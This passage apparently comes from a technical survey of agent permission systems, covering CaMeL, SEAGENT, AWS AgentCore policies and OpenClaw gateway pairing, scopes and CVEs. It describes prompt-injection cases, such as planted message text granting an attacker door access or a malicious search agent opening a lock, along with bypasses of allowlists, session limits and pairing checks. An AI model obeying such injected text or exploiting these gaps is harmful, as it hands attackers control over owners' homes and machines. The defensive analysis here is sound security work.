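Fixing the list of steps in advance also doesn't prevent an attacker from changing the arguments. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to grant door access to the owner's daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. Tracking the ID's origin would not obviously have helped, because the owner had told the agent to find the ID in that message.

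### SEAGENT: following text through the system

Ji and colleagues built SEAGENT, published in January 2026, to cover attacks that pass through several tools or agents before reaching a sensitive one. They first formalize their broad definition of privilege escalation. An action is a tool call with its arguments or a message from one agent to another, and T(q) is the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request q. An agent escalates its privileges if it ever takes an action outside T(q).

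The definition leaves T(q) to a hypothetical oracle that always knows what a request needs. Since nobody knows T(q) in advance, SEAGENT looks for paths by which untrusted text could reach a sensitive tool, rather than computing T(q). It will therefore let an agent send a needless but harmless message, even though the definition counts this as privilege escalation.

The definition leads to five routes of attack:

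- A malicious user gives the agent instructions directly.
- A tool returns text with instructions in it, such as the stranger's invitation.
- An attacker plants instructions in a database from which the agent retrieves background material, which researchers call RAG poisoning.
- One agent's message causes another, better-equipped agent to act, as in the confused deputy problem.
- An agent from an unverified source makes harmful calls itself.

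SEAGENT uses labels to follow these routes. Each tool has labels for what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute) and how much harm it could cause (low, moderate or high). Two more labels mark its output as personal or general, and as trusted or unfiltered. Agents and databases have similar labels for trust, and databases also have one for privacy. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, then corrected them by hand.

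During each request, SEAGENT builds a graph of how information passes between the user, agents and tools. In one example, a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, and the message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The graph runs from the user to the message agent, then to the settings agent and the uninstall tool. Before the tool runs, SEAGENT compares the graph with its policies, each of which describes a path and the labels along it.

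The tests used four policies. They block moderate- or high-risk writing and execution after an external tool has returned unfiltered text, and they block email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. They also prevent unfiltered databases and unverified agents from triggering any tool above low risk, regardless of how many steps are in between. A policy can also ask the user, who may refuse, allow the call once, or always allow that pattern.

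Unlike Cedar, SEAGENT resolves policy conflicts by trying the most specific policy first and stopping at the first match, so an "always allow" answer creates a specific exception that overrides a general ban. If no policy matches, SEAGENT allows the call, whereas Cedar blocks it. SEAGENT therefore allows flows that nobody foresaw.

In the household, these coarse labels would block a legitimate request. The calendar is an external service that strangers can write to, so its output should be labeled "unfiltered". If moving an event counts as a moderate-risk write, SEAGENT blocks the deletion requested in the invitation, but it also blocks the owner's request to find the dentist appointment and move it, because the agent has to read the calendar first.

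### What the four benchmarks measured

InjecAgent is a benchmark that plants instructions in tool results. Its attacks succeeded against an undefended agent between 7% and 46% of the time, depending on the type of harm. Ji and colleagues added attacks through poisoned databases, which succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time without a defence. SEAGENT blocked every attack in both sets. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, confines each tool to its own compartment under a central planner. It also blocked every attack planted in tool results, but attacks succeeded between 43% and 55% of the time when the poisoned material reached the planner. On AgentDojo, the overall attack success rate was 39.14% for the undefended agent, 0.82% for IsolateGPT and zero for SEAGENT.

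Ji and colleagues reported the zero on AgentDojo without reporting how many legitimate tasks SEAGENT let agents finish there. They measured legitimate work on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, a set of everyday tasks with 52 tools, and condensed each API-Bank conversation into a single request. A false alarm in these results is a harmless task that the defence treated as an attack.

| Tools per task | Correct calls, undefended | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAGENT | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAGENT |
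|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAGENT's memory component was off in these runs. Normally SEAGENT clears the agent's context and the graph after each request, and a separate model picks the earlier entries that the next request needs. Without this clearing, a web search in the morning would make an unrelated request in the afternoon look like an attack. With memory on and the original conversations restored, correctness averaged 68.29% for SEAGENT and 72.97% for the undefended agent, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74.39% to 50.00%.

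The last benchmark, from AWS, has teams of agents arrange travel and mortgages. SEAGENT's agents met 74.24% of their goals for travel and 63.11% for mortgages, compared with 71.97% and 52.46% for an undefended team. They also used at least 32% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). However, language models simulated the tools, so Ji and colleagues assigned no labels and enforced no policies. The gains therefore show the effect of the memory component, not how much legitimate teamwork the policies would block.

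Evidence on attacks between agents is also limited. No large benchmark existed, so Ji and colleagues used a case study. A web-search agent from an unverified source had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be opened before every search. Without SEAGENT, it broadcast the request and a trusted agent that controlled the locks opened the door. With SEAGENT, a policy blocked the call because the search agent was labeled "unfiltered" and the lock tool was labeled high-risk. The case shows that the mechanism works when the labels are right, but it does not establish a success rate.

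### Can a platform trust its tools?

SEAGENT assumes that its tools come from a trusted developer kit. Its "unfiltered" label covers tools that work as labeled but may return malicious text written by someone else. SEAGENT does not account for a tool that does something other than what its label states. For example, if a search tool also sent the query to an unknown third party, the graph would still show only that the agent called the tool and received an answer.

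Agent platforms often fail to meet this assumption. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, far more than any household or company could inspect. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool descriptions are themselves outside instructions, because the model has to follow them to use the tool. AMZPRO's description had already changed ChatGPT's behaviour in this way in 2023. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a malicious OpenClaw add-on that worked through the text the model read and never passed through the platform's command checks.

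Even when no tool is malicious, the person labelling them can easily make a mistake. Both of SEAGENT's false alarms on API-Bank occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool "trusted" in a real deployment. That would end the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker trigger the same tools by editing a Wikipedia page.

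### From research to a cloud product

AWS previewed its policy engine on December 2, 2025, as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes a gateway that intercepts every tool call and checks it against Cedar rules. AWS made the engine generally available on March 3, 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security staff can set rules for tools and their inputs without changing the agent's code. AWS says that once they attach a policy to a gateway, the gateway blocks everything that no policy permits, but this applies only to traffic that goes through it.

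On June 17, AWS added Guardrails, its detectors for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data, to the policy check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes them as inspecting both the inputs and the results of calls. They can catch things that a rule about tool names would miss. But they are still detectors, and policy engines were based on the belief that detection alone cannot guarantee anything.

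Cedar had another gap because it judges each request separately, while a rule such as "no email after reading a stranger's message" requires a record of earlier calls. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limit for agents whose work depends on the order of actions. AWS addressed it in August with temporal policies, which are rules about a session's history. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that a call can look safe in isolation but be harmful after earlier calls.

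Administrators write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. The rules can require an earlier event, count events or add up amounts. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. A household could likewise require approval for an event before it can be deleted. By late 2026, one policy engine could hold up to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three conditions on history, and no condition could look back more than 24 hours. Before enforcing a policy, administrators could run it in a log-only mode to see what it would block.

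The history is kept separately for each session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS warns that counts restart in a new session, so a caller can get around a limit of ten deletions per session by opening more sessions. A rule that forbids email after the agent has read a stranger's message also fails, because the new session has no record of that message. The share-sale rule still blocks the sale, because it requires a recorded approval and a new session has none. Where callers can choose the identifier freely, administrators should therefore prefer rules that allow an action only after a recorded event over rules that forbid an action after one, or have trusted code assign the sessions.

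AWS is stricter about changed rules than about changed sessions. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the service ends the policy engine's open temporal sessions, and the next request in each one fails. This interrupts people, but it prevents sessions from continuing under outdated rules.

### Who writes the policy?

One objection to these policy engines is that they move the difficulty from the model to whoever writes the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a user's request often leaves out details that a precise policy needs.

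Progent's release included policies for the four AgentDojo agents, but *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that its researchers had to write three more by hand for their comparison, covering GitHub, shopping and daily tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written Progent policies as error-prone despite the tools that check them. It adds that automatic updates still depend on the model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. Progent's own tests support this for users who approve every policy expansion.

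In an example in AWS's documentation, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy below it permits only amounts under $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would be refused. This harmless mistake errs towards refusal, and the customer would complain, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted for mechanisms that grant permission. The same mistake in a forbid rule could allow a payment that the company meant to block.

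Models can now do much of the policy writing. AWS converts plain-language rules into Cedar, and its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that turns whole policy documents into Dogwood. *RAISE* (2026) gives a model a written requirement and a schema, which lists the things a policy may refer to, and asks for Cedar rules that implement the requirement exactly. Users no longer need to learn a rule language, but they still need to read the generated policy, because a policy with the wrong comparison sign is still valid Cedar, and a solver that can compare two policies cannot check whether either does what its owner meant.

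The objection is strongest for a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance, and much weaker for an agent that only processes refunds. A company can write a few rules for the refund agent, test them and leave them in place. The assistant must run under either broad rules that permit too much or a new policy for each task.

### When a rule matches the wrong thing

Even a well-written rule fails if the policy engine misidentifies what it is checking. OpenClaw has an allowlist of commands that the agent may run on the owner's machine. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of 470 OpenClaw security advisories to this part of the platform. They trace this cluster to a single assumption, that a command can be identified by its text alone.

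The premise is false for ordinary command lines. People can write the same command in several ways, such as by abbreviating options or putting line breaks in unusual places. Some programs contain many other programs, so the name at the start of a line may give little indication of what will run. Settings in the surrounding environment can also change what a familiar command does. Each gave researchers a way around the allowlist, and closing one did not close the others. The allowlist does not check the program and options that the machine will execute after interpreting the text.

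Rules about mouse clicks are nearly useless for controlling browser agents, because a click at one spot may open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the web requests a browser sends, whatever clicks produced them. Web requests show more clearly than clicks what an action does, although ceLLMate depends on website developers to supply some of that information.

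A rule can also correctly limit where an agent sends data but fail to check what the data contains. Singh and Srinivasa asked a coding agent to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access. With the sandbox alone, the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set of runs and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required uploads. They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests only to approved addresses. This made the uploads work again, but it also allowed an attack that put a secret in a report, because the rule covered only the destination.

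Singh and Srinivasa checked the contents of each upload and blocked any that contained a complete line from a file of secrets, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter rule that accepted only one exact form of the status report stopped both attacks in a small follow-up, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When they standardized the formatting before the check, both harmless reports went through and the attacks still failed. These were small experiments with a single model, and the final version works only because a status report, unlike a personal email, has a predictable form.

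The household's calendar policy has this kind of weak point in its device tag condition. The engine permits the change if the tag is "laptop", and it relies on other code to verify that the caller is the laptop. If the gateway copies the tag supplied by the phone, a phone that sends "laptop" will get the laptop's permissions, even though the engine evaluates the rule correctly.

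## A personal agent gateway with paired devices and scopes, November 2025 to February 2026

A rule about the laptop works only if other code has correctly identified the laptop. In OpenClaw, the gateway identifies each client when it connects. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that its owner instructs through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates its public launch to November 2025. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, renamed it several times. Clawdbot's *docs*, an edit to the changelog for version 2026.1.8, records the change from Clawdis to Clawdbot, and by the end of January the project had become Moltbot and then OpenClaw.

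By early February, the project's GitHub page had over 149,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark (The Hacker News, 2026). Stars measure interest more than use, but CyberInsider reported that the number of running copies also rose, from 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January. Each copy had a gateway that could reach its owner's messages, files and command line. Researchers could read the gateway's code and its full history of changes. The project also published its security advisories, and Suwansathit and colleagues later sorted 470 of them. For these reasons, OpenClaw's gateway probably became the most closely examined permission system of its kind.

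OpenClaw's permission system came later than the platform itself. In the protocol document's revision history, the lines on roles, scopes and pairing first appear on January 19, 2026, and those on device tokens a day later. The system was less than two weeks old when most of those 21,000 copies appeared.

### Two roles and six scopes

Each client connects to the gateway as an operator or a node, and this role limits the methods it may call. Operators control the platform and include the command-line program, the browser-based Control UI and automation scripts. Nodes let the gateway use a device's capabilities, such as its camera, screen or command execution. One device can hold both roles, so the owner's phone could read conversations as an operator and take pictures as a node. A node declares its capabilities when it connects, and the gateway checks this claim against its own list of allowed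 commands.

Scopes divide the operator role further. In mid-2026, OpenClaw documented six:

| Scope | What it allows | Other scopes it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| operator.read | Viewing status, lists, logs and conversations | None |
| operator.write | Sending messages, calling tools, passing commands to nodes | operator.read |
| operator.admin | Changing the configuration, updating the platform, high-risk approvals | All |
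| operator.pairing | Approving and removing devices, replacing and revoking their tokens | None |
| operator.approvals | Answering requests to run commands or plugin actions | None |
| operator.talk.secrets | Reading the voice settings with their secrets | None |

The household's laptop needs only the admin scope, because admin satisfies the other five. A client with only the approvals scope can allow a command to run but does not receive the conversation that led to it, because OpenClaw sends chat messages and tool results only to clients with the read scope. A client with the write scope can call tools directly as well as send the agent messages.

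The January design had the first five scopes, and the scope for voice secrets came later. By September, OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake* listed eight scopes and a third role, called worker, for cloud machines that run tasks. By October there were ten scopes, and the two newest let a person read conversations or continue their own without general read or write access to the gateway. This suggests that the original read and write scopes were too coarse for teams.

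### Pairing a kitchen tablet

Suppose the owner puts a tablet in the kitchen to show conversations and send messages, so it needs the read and write scopes. The tablet's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share with anyone. It uses a short fingerprint of the public key as its device ID.

When the tablet opens a connection, the gateway sends a challenge containing a random value and the time. The tablet replies with its role, the scopes it wants, its device ID, its public key and the gateway's shared secret. It uses its private key to sign the role, the scopes and the random value. An eavesdropper cannot replay the reply later because each connection uses a new random value. The January version of Clawdbot's *Gateway protocol (WebSocket)* (2026) required only clients on other machines to sign the random value. On February 22 the project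 extended the requirement to every connection.

The signature proves that the tablet holds the private key and asked for these scopes, but not that the owner agreed to them. The gateway finds no pairing record under the tablet's ID, so it files a pending request, and the tablet's attempt to connect ends.

The owner then lists the pending requests on the laptop and approves the tablet's. Clawdbot's *feat*, the January 20 code change that added device tokens, also added the commands for this step. The ordinary list showed each device's name, role, network address and the age of its request, but not the scopes. This omission was serious because the project's own client library requested admin scope by default, so an owner could give a device admin access without seeing that it had requested it.

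Once the owner approves, the gateway writes the tablet's role and scopes into the pairing record as its approved baseline. It also creates a device token, a random string valid for that device in that role. The tablet connects again, receives the token and saves it in a file that other users of the device cannot read.

In the January code, the approval function received only the request's number and did not compare the approver's scopes with those requested, so a client with the pairing scope but not admin scope could approve a request for admin scope. By mid-2026 the approver had to hold each requested scope or have admin scope. This rule enforces attenuation, which means that a client cannot pass on more authority than it has. A script that connected with the shared secret and only the pairing and read scopes could approve a read-only device, but not the kitchen tablet. The rules were stricter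 for a paired device that logged in with its own token. Without admin scope, it could approve only requests for itself.

In one of OpenClaw's two pairing systems, the scopes needed to approve a node depend on what the node can do. Approving a node that offers no commands requires only the pairing scope, approving one with ordinary commands also requires write, and approving one that can run programs requires admin. Approving a device was once enough to switch on its node commands, but according to OpenClaw's release notes, a test version of March 31 began requiring a separate node approval first.

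### Reconnecting and revoking

The next morning the tablet wakes and reconnects. It signs a new challenge and presents its device token instead of the shared secret. The gateway looks up the tablet's record and its token for the operator role. It refuses the connection if the owner has revoked that token, if the presented token doesn't match the stored one, or if the tablet requests a scope the token lacks. Otherwise the tablet regains read and write access without anyone's approval.

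In January, the gateway made this comparison literally, so it rejected a request for read scope made with a token that had only admin scope. Later rules let admin stand in for read. The client library also reused its saved token without the scopes saved with it. If the tablet's software named no scopes, the library requested admin scope with a token that covered only read and write, and the gateway rejected the request. OpenClaw later documented that clients should reuse the saved scopes with the saved token.

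Under the later rules, when a paired device asks for more than its approved baseline, the gateway treats this as a scope upgrade and files a new pending request for the owner. Between February and June, researchers found several connection paths on which the gateway skipped that step.

Suppose a visitor takes the tablet. The owner revokes its operator token from the laptop, which has admin scope. The gateway records the revocation time and rejects the token at the next connection.

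However, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34503* (2026), versions before 2026.3.28 did not close open connections when an owner revoked a token or removed a device. This is the stale check that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and it let the visitor continue until something forced the tablet to reconnect. OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) records the same gap in versions before 2026.3.31 for rotation, which replaces a token with a new one. The first entry has a severity of 8.6 out of 10 and the second only 2.3, though in both cases a thief can keep using a connection that the owner meant to end.

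In the January code, revocation cancelled the tablet's token but left its pairing record in place. If the tablet still had the shared secret from its first connection, it could also use that to get a new device token, so the owner had to change the shared secret as well. The gateway issues a separate token for each role, so a phone that is both an operator and a node needs two revocations. Neither would stop messages sent from the owner's WhatsApp account on the same phone, because those reach the agent through the chat service.

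In January, rotating a token could also widen access, because the caller could name new scopes for the replacement token and the code did not compare them with the pairing record. By May, OpenClaw had limited rotation to the device's approved role and the caller's own scopes. The gateway also stopped showing the new token to anyone except the device it belonged to.

### Ways around pairing

Pairing costs the owner some attention each time, and four paths avoid or shorten it:

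- **The shared secret.** Scripts and programs written for OpenAI's interface can call the gateway over HTTP with the shared secret and no device identity. By mid-2026 such a caller received the full default set of operator scopes, even if it had asked for fewer.
- **Local loopback.** A program on the gateway's own machine connects over loopback, a network address that other machines cannot reach. The gateway can approve its pairing automatically, so an owner sitting at the machine does not have to approve their own browser.
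- **The trusted proxy.** Some owners put a server in front of the gateway that logs people in and passes on their identity in the headers of each request. People can then use an existing login and open the Control UI without pairing the browser.
- **The internal backend client.** The gateway's own helper processes may connect over loopback with the shared secret and no device identity. This keeps internal jobs, such as updating the session of a secondary agent, from failing because an old pairing record lists too few scopes.

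On these paths the gateway accepts a connection based on where it comes from or what the caller knows, without anyone having approved that particular client. If a path also grants administrator rights, the client has implicit admin, meaning its authority comes from the path rather than from an approval. A loopback connection shows that a program is running on the same machine as the gateway, but that program may be a browser displaying an untrusted web page. Any program could copy the name and mode that the backend client uses to identify itself, so the protection comes from the loopback address together with the secret.

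The project repeatedly changed the limits of these paths. On January 21 it extended automatic approval to the gateway machine's own address on a tailnet, a private network built with the Tailscale service. By May such connections needed approval again. In the March 31 test version, a gateway set up for a trusted proxy stopped accepting tokenless callers from the same machine. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*, the gateway erased any scopes declared by an operator without a device identity, except on paths with a named exemption, such as the internal backend client's.

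The Control UI also had exceptions. Clawdbot's January code change, *fix*, made the gateway refuse browsers that connected over unencrypted HTTP without a device identity, but it included a setting that restored token-only access. Another setting, described as a severe security downgrade for emergencies, turned off the device check entirely. Neither setting appears in the September list of exceptions.

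Phones can also start pairing by scanning a setup code. In May, scanning the code gave the phone only a node token, so it could provide access to its camera but not control anything. By September, the phone also received an operator token with the read, write, approvals and voice-secret scopes, but it still could not approve devices or change the configuration.

### One gateway for people who trust each other

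OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), in its wording of February 26, assumes "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", meaning one person with a personal assistant. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* later widened this to include a team whose members trust each other. The project calls scopes a guardrail within that boundary for the control plane, the functions that configure and administer the platform. OpenClaw's developers never intended scopes to separate people who might attack one another, so parties who don't trust each other should run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

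For the household, the read-only phone is a good use of scopes. The owner trusts the phone, and the limit reduces the damage from a mistake or a theft. Scopes do not, however, restrict a lodger who messages the agent. By default, when a stranger messages the agent, Clawdbot replies with a short code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. This process is also called pairing, but it grants no scopes. It lets the person talk to the agent, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority over those tools. Once approved, a lodger with no scopes could ask the agent to unlock the front door. Under the project's model, the lodger needs a second gateway. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes an experimental command that sets up one isolated gateway for each such party.

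The trust model also determines which reports the project accepts as vulnerabilities. The project closes reports of prompt injection that don't show a bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox. It also closes reports that one operator can read another's conversations on a shared gateway. By September the default settings let the agent run commands on the owner's machine without asking, and the project described this as intentional.

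OpenClaw has treated scope escalation as a flaw, even though everyone who can connect is arguably already trusted. OSV records a February advisory about devices that could claim admin scope before anyone approved their pairing. It concerned callers who already had the shared secret. OpenClaw's documentation treats those callers as trusted operators and gives them full default scopes over HTTP, yet the project fixed the flaw that let them gain the same access through an unpaired device. The fix makes sense if the pairing record is meant to limit a device's access, but it leaves the shared secret with different powers depending on how a client connects.

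### CVE-2026-25253, the leaked gateway token

The flaw that first drew wide attention to the gateway was in its browser interface, the Control UI. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the Control UI took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, without validating it. As soon as the page loaded, the interface connected to that address and sent the gateway token stored in the browser. If an attacker had written the link, the token went to the attacker's server.

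The client did not check that the user had chosen this gateway before the browser sent it a credential. The fix asks the user to confirm a new gateway address. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives January 30 as the release date of the fixed version, 2026.1.29.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the security researcher Mav Levin turned the leak into control of the whole machine. Most gateways accepted connections only over loopback, so a stolen token was useless from outside. But Levin found that the gateway did not check which website had caused a browser to connect. A hostile page could therefore reach the gateway through the victim's own browser. The connection arrived over loopback, where OpenClaw could approve new devices automatically, so pairing was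 at its weakest on this route.

The stolen token carried the admin and approvals scopes. With these, Levin could turn off the prompts that asked the owner to confirm dangerous commands, and make commands run directly on the machine instead of in an isolated container. Both protections were meant to contain a misled agent, but anyone with the admin scope can change the settings that control them.

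Published descriptions of the flaw disagree. Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-25253* calls it an authentication bypass in the gateway that also allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. But according to the advisory, the victim's browser made the connection, and the attacker then logged in with a genuine token. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) describes tokens leaking in the gateway's responses, while the advisory describes the Control UI sending the token in its opening message. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same mechanism as the advisory but lists the flaw under a different class of weakness. The University of Toronto dates the first public disclosure to February 3, two days after depthfirst published its account.

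depthfirst advised owners to upgrade and to replace any token that might have leaked. The update changed what the browser interface would do with a token, but a copy already in an attacker's hands still worked. If that copy was the shared secret, replacing it meant giving the new one to every client that still relied on it.

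## Clients that claimed administrator scopes when they connected again, February to June 2026

The token that leaked in January was a genuine administrator's token, so the gateway would accept it even when working correctly. From February to May, OpenClaw's developers fixed nine flaws of a different kind, in which a client sent information about itself when it connected and the gateway acted on it without properly checking it against an approval. Seven gave the client operator scopes that nobody had approved, in most cases including admin, and the other two let a node offer more commands than it should have. A self-declared scope is a permission that a client declares for itself and that the server has not checked against an approval.

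### What a returning client should receive

Suppose the household's read-only phone reconnects and its software requests the read and admin scopes, although its pairing record lists only read. The software may have a bug, or a thief may have altered it, but the gateway can't distinguish these cases and doesn't need to.

Let R be the set of scopes the client requests and A the set of scopes its approved baseline implies. Because admin satisfies every other scope and write satisfies read, A can be larger than the list in the record. The connection should receive the scopes that are in both sets, and the rest of the request should wait for approval:

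- live grant = R ∩ A
- awaiting approval = R − A

For the phone, R is {read, admin} and A is {read}. The phone gets read access immediately and keeps showing conversations while its request for admin waits for the owner's decision. The laptop's record lists admin, so its A contains every scope. If the laptop requests only read, it gets only read, because a client doesn't have to take every scope it is approved for.

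A requested scope can also imply others. If the phone asked for admin alone, R and A would have nothing in common, and the rule, read literally, would give the phone no access. A gateway that expands R first, because an administrator may also read, would give it read access. Both readings are safe because the grant can't include any scope outside A. OpenClaw's October 2026 rules expand scopes when applying limits on named roles, so an admin-only grant under a role limited to write still allows write access.

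On a flawed gateway, the phone makes the same request and adds a label that belongs to the gateway's own helper processes. The gateway skips the pairing record for connections with that label, so the live grant is R and the phone becomes an administrator. Its record still lists only read, so an owner who checks the paired devices sees nothing wrong. With another fault, the gateway compares R with A, finds that admin is missing, files a request for it and approves the request itself. The record now lists admin, so the phone will also get it the next time it connects. OpenClaw had faults resembling both until version 2026.3.25.

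The repaired gateway doesn't follow the set rule exactly. When an ordinary paired device reconnects and asks for too much, the gateway refuses the whole connection instead of narrowing it, and creates a pending upgrade request. According to CoClaw, a third-party help site, the gateway closes the connection with the message "pairing required" until somebody approves the upgrade. A device token that doesn't cover the requested scopes produces a scope-mismatch error, which OpenClaw tells client developers not to present as a bad token. The phone would therefore lose its read access too, until the owner approved admin or the phone's software reconnected and asked only for read.

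Refusing the request prevents a script from starting a job with fewer scopes than it requested and failing halfway through. But it can also cut off a working device that requests slightly too many scopes, which tempts developers to make exceptions, as OpenClaw did for its internal helper processes.

By October, one kind of client, a browser with limited access to the Control UI, could do what the set rule describes. It can request admin from its inbox while its existing connection stays open. The gateway ties the request to the device identity that signed the connection and, after approval, sends the new token only to the browser waiting for it. If the person's role excludes admin, the gateway denies the request without filing it. It checks the role again after approval, in case an administrator has lowered it.

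### February: an unapproved device and a false platform

Anyone can create a key pair, so a device identity proves little until an owner has approved it. In CVE-2026-32042, a client that knew the shared secret attached a new device identity, signed it with its own key and requested admin scope. The gateway granted the scope before anyone had approved the device. It should have checked for a pairing record and, finding none, filed a request.

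According to OSV, the flaw existed only in versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw by requiring pairing whenever an operator used the shared secret with a device identity. The fix kept existing exceptions for the Control UI, including browsers connecting through a trusted proxy. A flaw in that proxy path needed a separate fix in May.

The next version, OpenClaw 2026.2.26, fixed a flaw that let a paired node misreport its platform when it reconnected. The gateway decides which commands a node may offer partly by its platform. If the policy allowed more commands on desktop computers than on phones, a paired phone could reconnect as a desktop computer and qualify for the longer list. GitLab's *GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf* (2026) attributes the flaw to two fields, the platform and the device family, which the gateway accepted from the client although the device's signature did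 not cover them.

Signing the two fields stops anyone else from changing them in transit, but a dishonest node holds its own key and can sign a false platform. To catch that, the gateway must compare the signed value with the one it recorded at pairing. Under OpenClaw's September rules, the preferred signature format covers both fields, and the recorded values govern the node's commands when it reconnects. The gateway still accepts an older format that omits the fields, so the recorded values are the only protection for clients that use it.

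Recorded values also cause problems for legitimate devices, because a system update can change how a device reports its platform. Under the June rules in OpenClaw's *Gateway-owned pairing*, the gateway may approve such a change automatically only for a local non-browser program that has already proved it holds a valid credential. Remote devices and browsers need a new approval. A person must always review a request for wider scopes or a new public key.

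### March: several ways to become an administrator

After the February repair, a client that presented an unapproved device had to pair, but one that presented no device could still connect without pairing. GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-22172. Some backend connections logged in with the shared secret and kept whatever scopes they declared, including admin. The gateway had no approval to check those scopes against, because a shared secret doesn't identify a device.

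Under the set rule, a client without a record has an empty A, so its grant should also be empty. Version 2026.3.12 enforced this for clients other than the Control UI by clearing any scope that a shared-secret connection declared without tying it to a device. The client could still connect, but calls that need a scope would fail.

Version 2026.3.22 extended the clearing of scopes to connections through a trusted proxy. According to OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026), Control UI sessions that connected this way without a device identity could previously also keep privileged scopes they had declared. The fix still allowed these sessions to connect but removed those scopes. The code that admitted clients was in a different file from the code that limited their scopes, so a developer could change the admission code and overlook the scopes.

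The same version fixed a flaw that let someone with only the pairing scope approve a device for broader scopes. According to Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, the fix passed the approver's scopes to the approval function, which then rejected any requested scope the approver lacked. But a chat command for approving devices called the same function without passing those scopes. GitLab's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026), published on March 31, describes this omission as reopening the escalation.

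Version 2026.3.25 fixed two more reconnect flaws. The first, CVE-2026-35663, involved a label that a client could use to claim it was part of the gateway's backend. An operator without admin scope could reconnect with this label and request admin, and the gateway skipped pairing. Unlike the client with no device, this one had an approved baseline of scopes, but the gateway did not check the request against it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9HJH-FR4F-GXC4* (2026), the patch removed the skip and required pairing whenever the requested scopes exceeded the baseline.

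In CVE-2026-35625, when a paired device reconnected from the gateway's own machine with the shared secret and requested broader scopes, the gateway automatically approved the upgrade. OSV's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026) describes a device using this to go from read to admin access and then run code on a node. After the patch, a reconnect that widens a device's scopes needs explicit approval even on that machine.

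Version 2026.3.31 fixed another flaw in logins through the trusted proxy, CVE-2026-41404. The previous fix, nine days earlier going by the version numbers, had cleared self-declared scopes for the Control UI but not for other clients. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35787* (2026) calls this an incomplete clearing of scopes. Other clients could log in through the proxy, declare operator scopes, including admin, and keep them. The gateway did not check what a user was allowed to do after the proxy had identified them.

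### April and May: extra commands and cached authority

CVE-2026-42432 let a node obtain the easier approval meant for nodes that cannot run programs, then reconnect with a longer list of commands. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes the added commands as including some that run programs, and says the reconnection did not trigger a new approval. The gateway did not compare the new list with the approved one. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this.

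OpenClaw took longer to document consistently what a node approval covers. In June, *Gateway-owned pairing* said that pairing did not fix a node's commands, which came from whatever the node declared at each connection, subject to the gateway's general policy. Yet *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5*, the notes for a May test release, describes the gateway hiding a node's new commands, capabilities and permissions until approval, so an owner who relied on the June page would have misunderstood what approval did. By October, OpenClaw's documentation described approval as recording the node's set of commands.

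In the last flaw in the series, CVE-2026-53821, a person with restricted access opened the Control UI through the trusted proxy and presented a new, unapproved device identity with high scopes. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the gateway accepted those scopes before tying them to an approved pairing or to the proxy's authorization. It then stored admin as the live connection's authority. Later calls relied on that stored value, so the person remained an administrator until the connection closed or the gateway checked it again.

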